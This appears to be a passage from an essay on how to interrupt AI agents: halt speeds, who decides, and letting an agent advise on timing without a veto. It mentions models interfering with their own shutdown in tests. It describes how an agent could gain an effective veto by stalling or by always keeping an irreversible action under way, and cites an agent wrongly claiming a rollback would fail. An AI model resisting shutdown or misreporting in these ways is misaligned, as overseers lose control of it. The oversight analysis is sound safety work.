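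Some models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests, so companies can't rely on written rules alone. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that a central system can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. That is much faster than any of the legal procedures above, but whether it is fast enough depends on the work. If 10,000 agents each make one tool call every five seconds, they make 70,000 calls in 35 seconds. If 0.8% of those are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, the agents take 560 irreversible actions after the order. OpenAI's research jobs probably do far less in the outside world, but a company with that many agents handling money would want to cut off their bank access first.

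Halting the output also doesn't recall a request the agent has already sent or stop a program it has already started. The 35 seconds measure how soon the model stops producing output, and everything the agent started may take much longer to finish.

### Comparing the people and systems that could decide

Shavit and colleagues wanted several parties to be able to stop an agent. The table compares six possible deciders.

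| Decider | Knowledge | Speed | Incentives | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Knows what the task is for, often not which step it has reached | Seconds if watching, hours if asleep | Wants the job done, and may ignore harm to outsiders | To an employer, or for the user's own losses |
| Domain professional, such as an accountant | Knows what a stop would do to the people affected | Minutes if on duty | Wants to avoid blame for a bad stop | To an employer, and often a licensing body |
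| The agent | Knows the current step best | Almost instant | Depends on its training, and may be faulty | None of its own |
| Automatic trigger | Knows only what it measures | Almost instant | None, but it reflects its designer's priorities | Through its designer and owner |
| Developer | Sees problems across many customers, but little of each task | Seconds to hours | Loses money and reputation by stopping its product | To customers, courts and regulators |
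| Government | May have intelligence that companies lack, but knows least about each task | Hours to weeks | Public safety, and sometimes politics | To courts and voters |

No one is best in every column, and the differences depend mostly on how broad the stop is. A user or an accountant is well placed to stop one agent but should not stop a model that thousands of companies use. A developer may be the only one to notice the same fault appearing everywhere. A government is useful mainly when a developer refuses to act, or when officials know of a danger they can't share.

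The biggest weakness of leaving interruption to developers is their incentives. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that companies have little incentive to use a kill switch, even one that is easy to build, because shutting down is expensive and helps competitors. This is a strong argument for letting someone outside the company order a stop. The June shutdown is an equally strong argument for limiting that power, because Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon made it hard for outsiders to tell whether the order was about safety.

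Professionals in the field where an agent works should have a bigger role than the proposals give them. In the largest sedation trial, bedside nurses could restart a sedative without waiting for a doctor because they could see the patient. Similarly, an accountant may know that a payment due today covers somebody's wages, which neither the developer nor the government could know.

But professionals will use this authority badly if their employers punish them for being careful. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an agent is faulty, and a faulty agent would do $50,000 of harm before the next review. Leaving it running costs $10,000 on average, so an accountant who can stop it for $2,000 clearly should, even though four times out of five nothing will be wrong and the $2,000 will be wasted. If the employer complains about those four cases, its accountants will soon start to wait instead. Employers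 should judge a stop by what the person knew at the time.

Fear of blame can't delay an automatic trigger, and when harm grows by the second, as it did at Knight Capital, automatic triggers are the only realistic choice. But they also produce false alarms. If a company runs 1,000 agents and checks each one every minute, a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 checks means about 14 false alarms a day. That is tolerable if an alarm only holds outgoing payments until someone looks, but not if it kills the agent in the middle of its work. An automatic trigger should therefore normally take the mildest action that contains the harm and leave any further action to a person.

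In Hall's article, Nitzberg also worries more generally that people may have to decide before they have all the information, which takes time to gather. It is easier to decide beforehand which signs justify which stop, as in the nurses' protocols, which used heart rates and breathing. The Stanford researcher Eran Kahana makes the same point in the article, saying that a company without the right policies has "no prayer" of making a kill switch work.

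### Letting the agent advise but not veto

The agent usually has the best information about whether a stop would come at a bad moment, but it may also be malfunctioning. One proposal is to let it advise on the timing of a stop without giving it a veto. For example, an agent could respond to a stop request by reporting that a payment is open and will settle in 30 seconds. The operator could then wait or stop the agent anyway.

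An example with invented figures shows when this helps. Suppose an invoice agent is in the middle of a payment 20% of the time, and stopping it then costs $500 in repairs. Stopping it between payments costs nothing. A healthy agent never needs more than 30 seconds to finish a payment. A faulty agent does $2,000 of harm a minute, always asks for the full 30 seconds, and is still in the middle of a payment when that time runs out.

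- If operators ignore the agent and stop it at once, each stop costs 0.2 × $500 = $100 on average.
- If they give it up to 30 seconds, stopping a healthy agent costs nothing, and stopping a faulty one costs $1,000 + $500 = $1,500.
- If the agent has a veto, and operators need an hour to get around it, stopping a faulty one costs at least 60 × $2,000 = $120,000.

Taking the agent's advice is better than ignoring it if fewer than one in 15 of the agents being stopped are faulty, since $1,500/15 = $100. Giving the agent a veto is better than ignoring it only if fewer than one in 1,200 are. So the advice is worth taking for a routine patch, when the operator has no particular reason to suspect a fault. If the operator is stopping the agent because it seems faulty, the chance of a fault is probably well above one in 15, and the operator should stop it at once.

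The 30-second limit is essential because an agent that can keep asking for more time effectively has a veto. An agent could also gain a veto if it always had something irreversible under way, so that every moment seemed a bad time to interrupt. A company can prevent this by requiring the agent to reach a safe point at regular intervals, just as OpenAI's timer puts an end to the delay.

An agent's advice can also be wrong when the agent isn't trying to avoid being stopped. Replit's agent, for example, said a rollback wouldn't work, but it did. The advice is most useful for things no other system records, such as a promise to call a supplier back by five o'clock.

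A harder objection is that the person ordering the stop may be an attacker. A factory can let anyone press the emergency stop button because they have to be standing next to it, but a message can come from anywhere. Obeying every stop message would make an agent very easy to sabotage, while letting it judge which ones are genuine would give it something close to a veto. Software outside the agent should therefore check who sent the order and then carry it out, much as Munirathinam's program ended the agent's loop without asking the agent.

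The hardest case is still a malfunctioning agent that is helping in a life-threatening emergency. The agent may be right that stopping it would kill someone, and under this proposal the operator could stop it anyway. An exception for emergencies would save that person, but a faulty agent could then claim an emergency at any time. A better answer is to let a system independent of the agent block routine interruptions. A hospital could block patches to an agent while a bedside monitor showed that a patient was in danger, just as Abbott's programmer blocks an update while the patient's heart is racing. The block shouldn't apply to an emergency stop, because the agent itself may be endangering the patient. A doctor or nurse at the bedside would have to decide whether to use the emergency stop, and would need something ready to take the agent's place.
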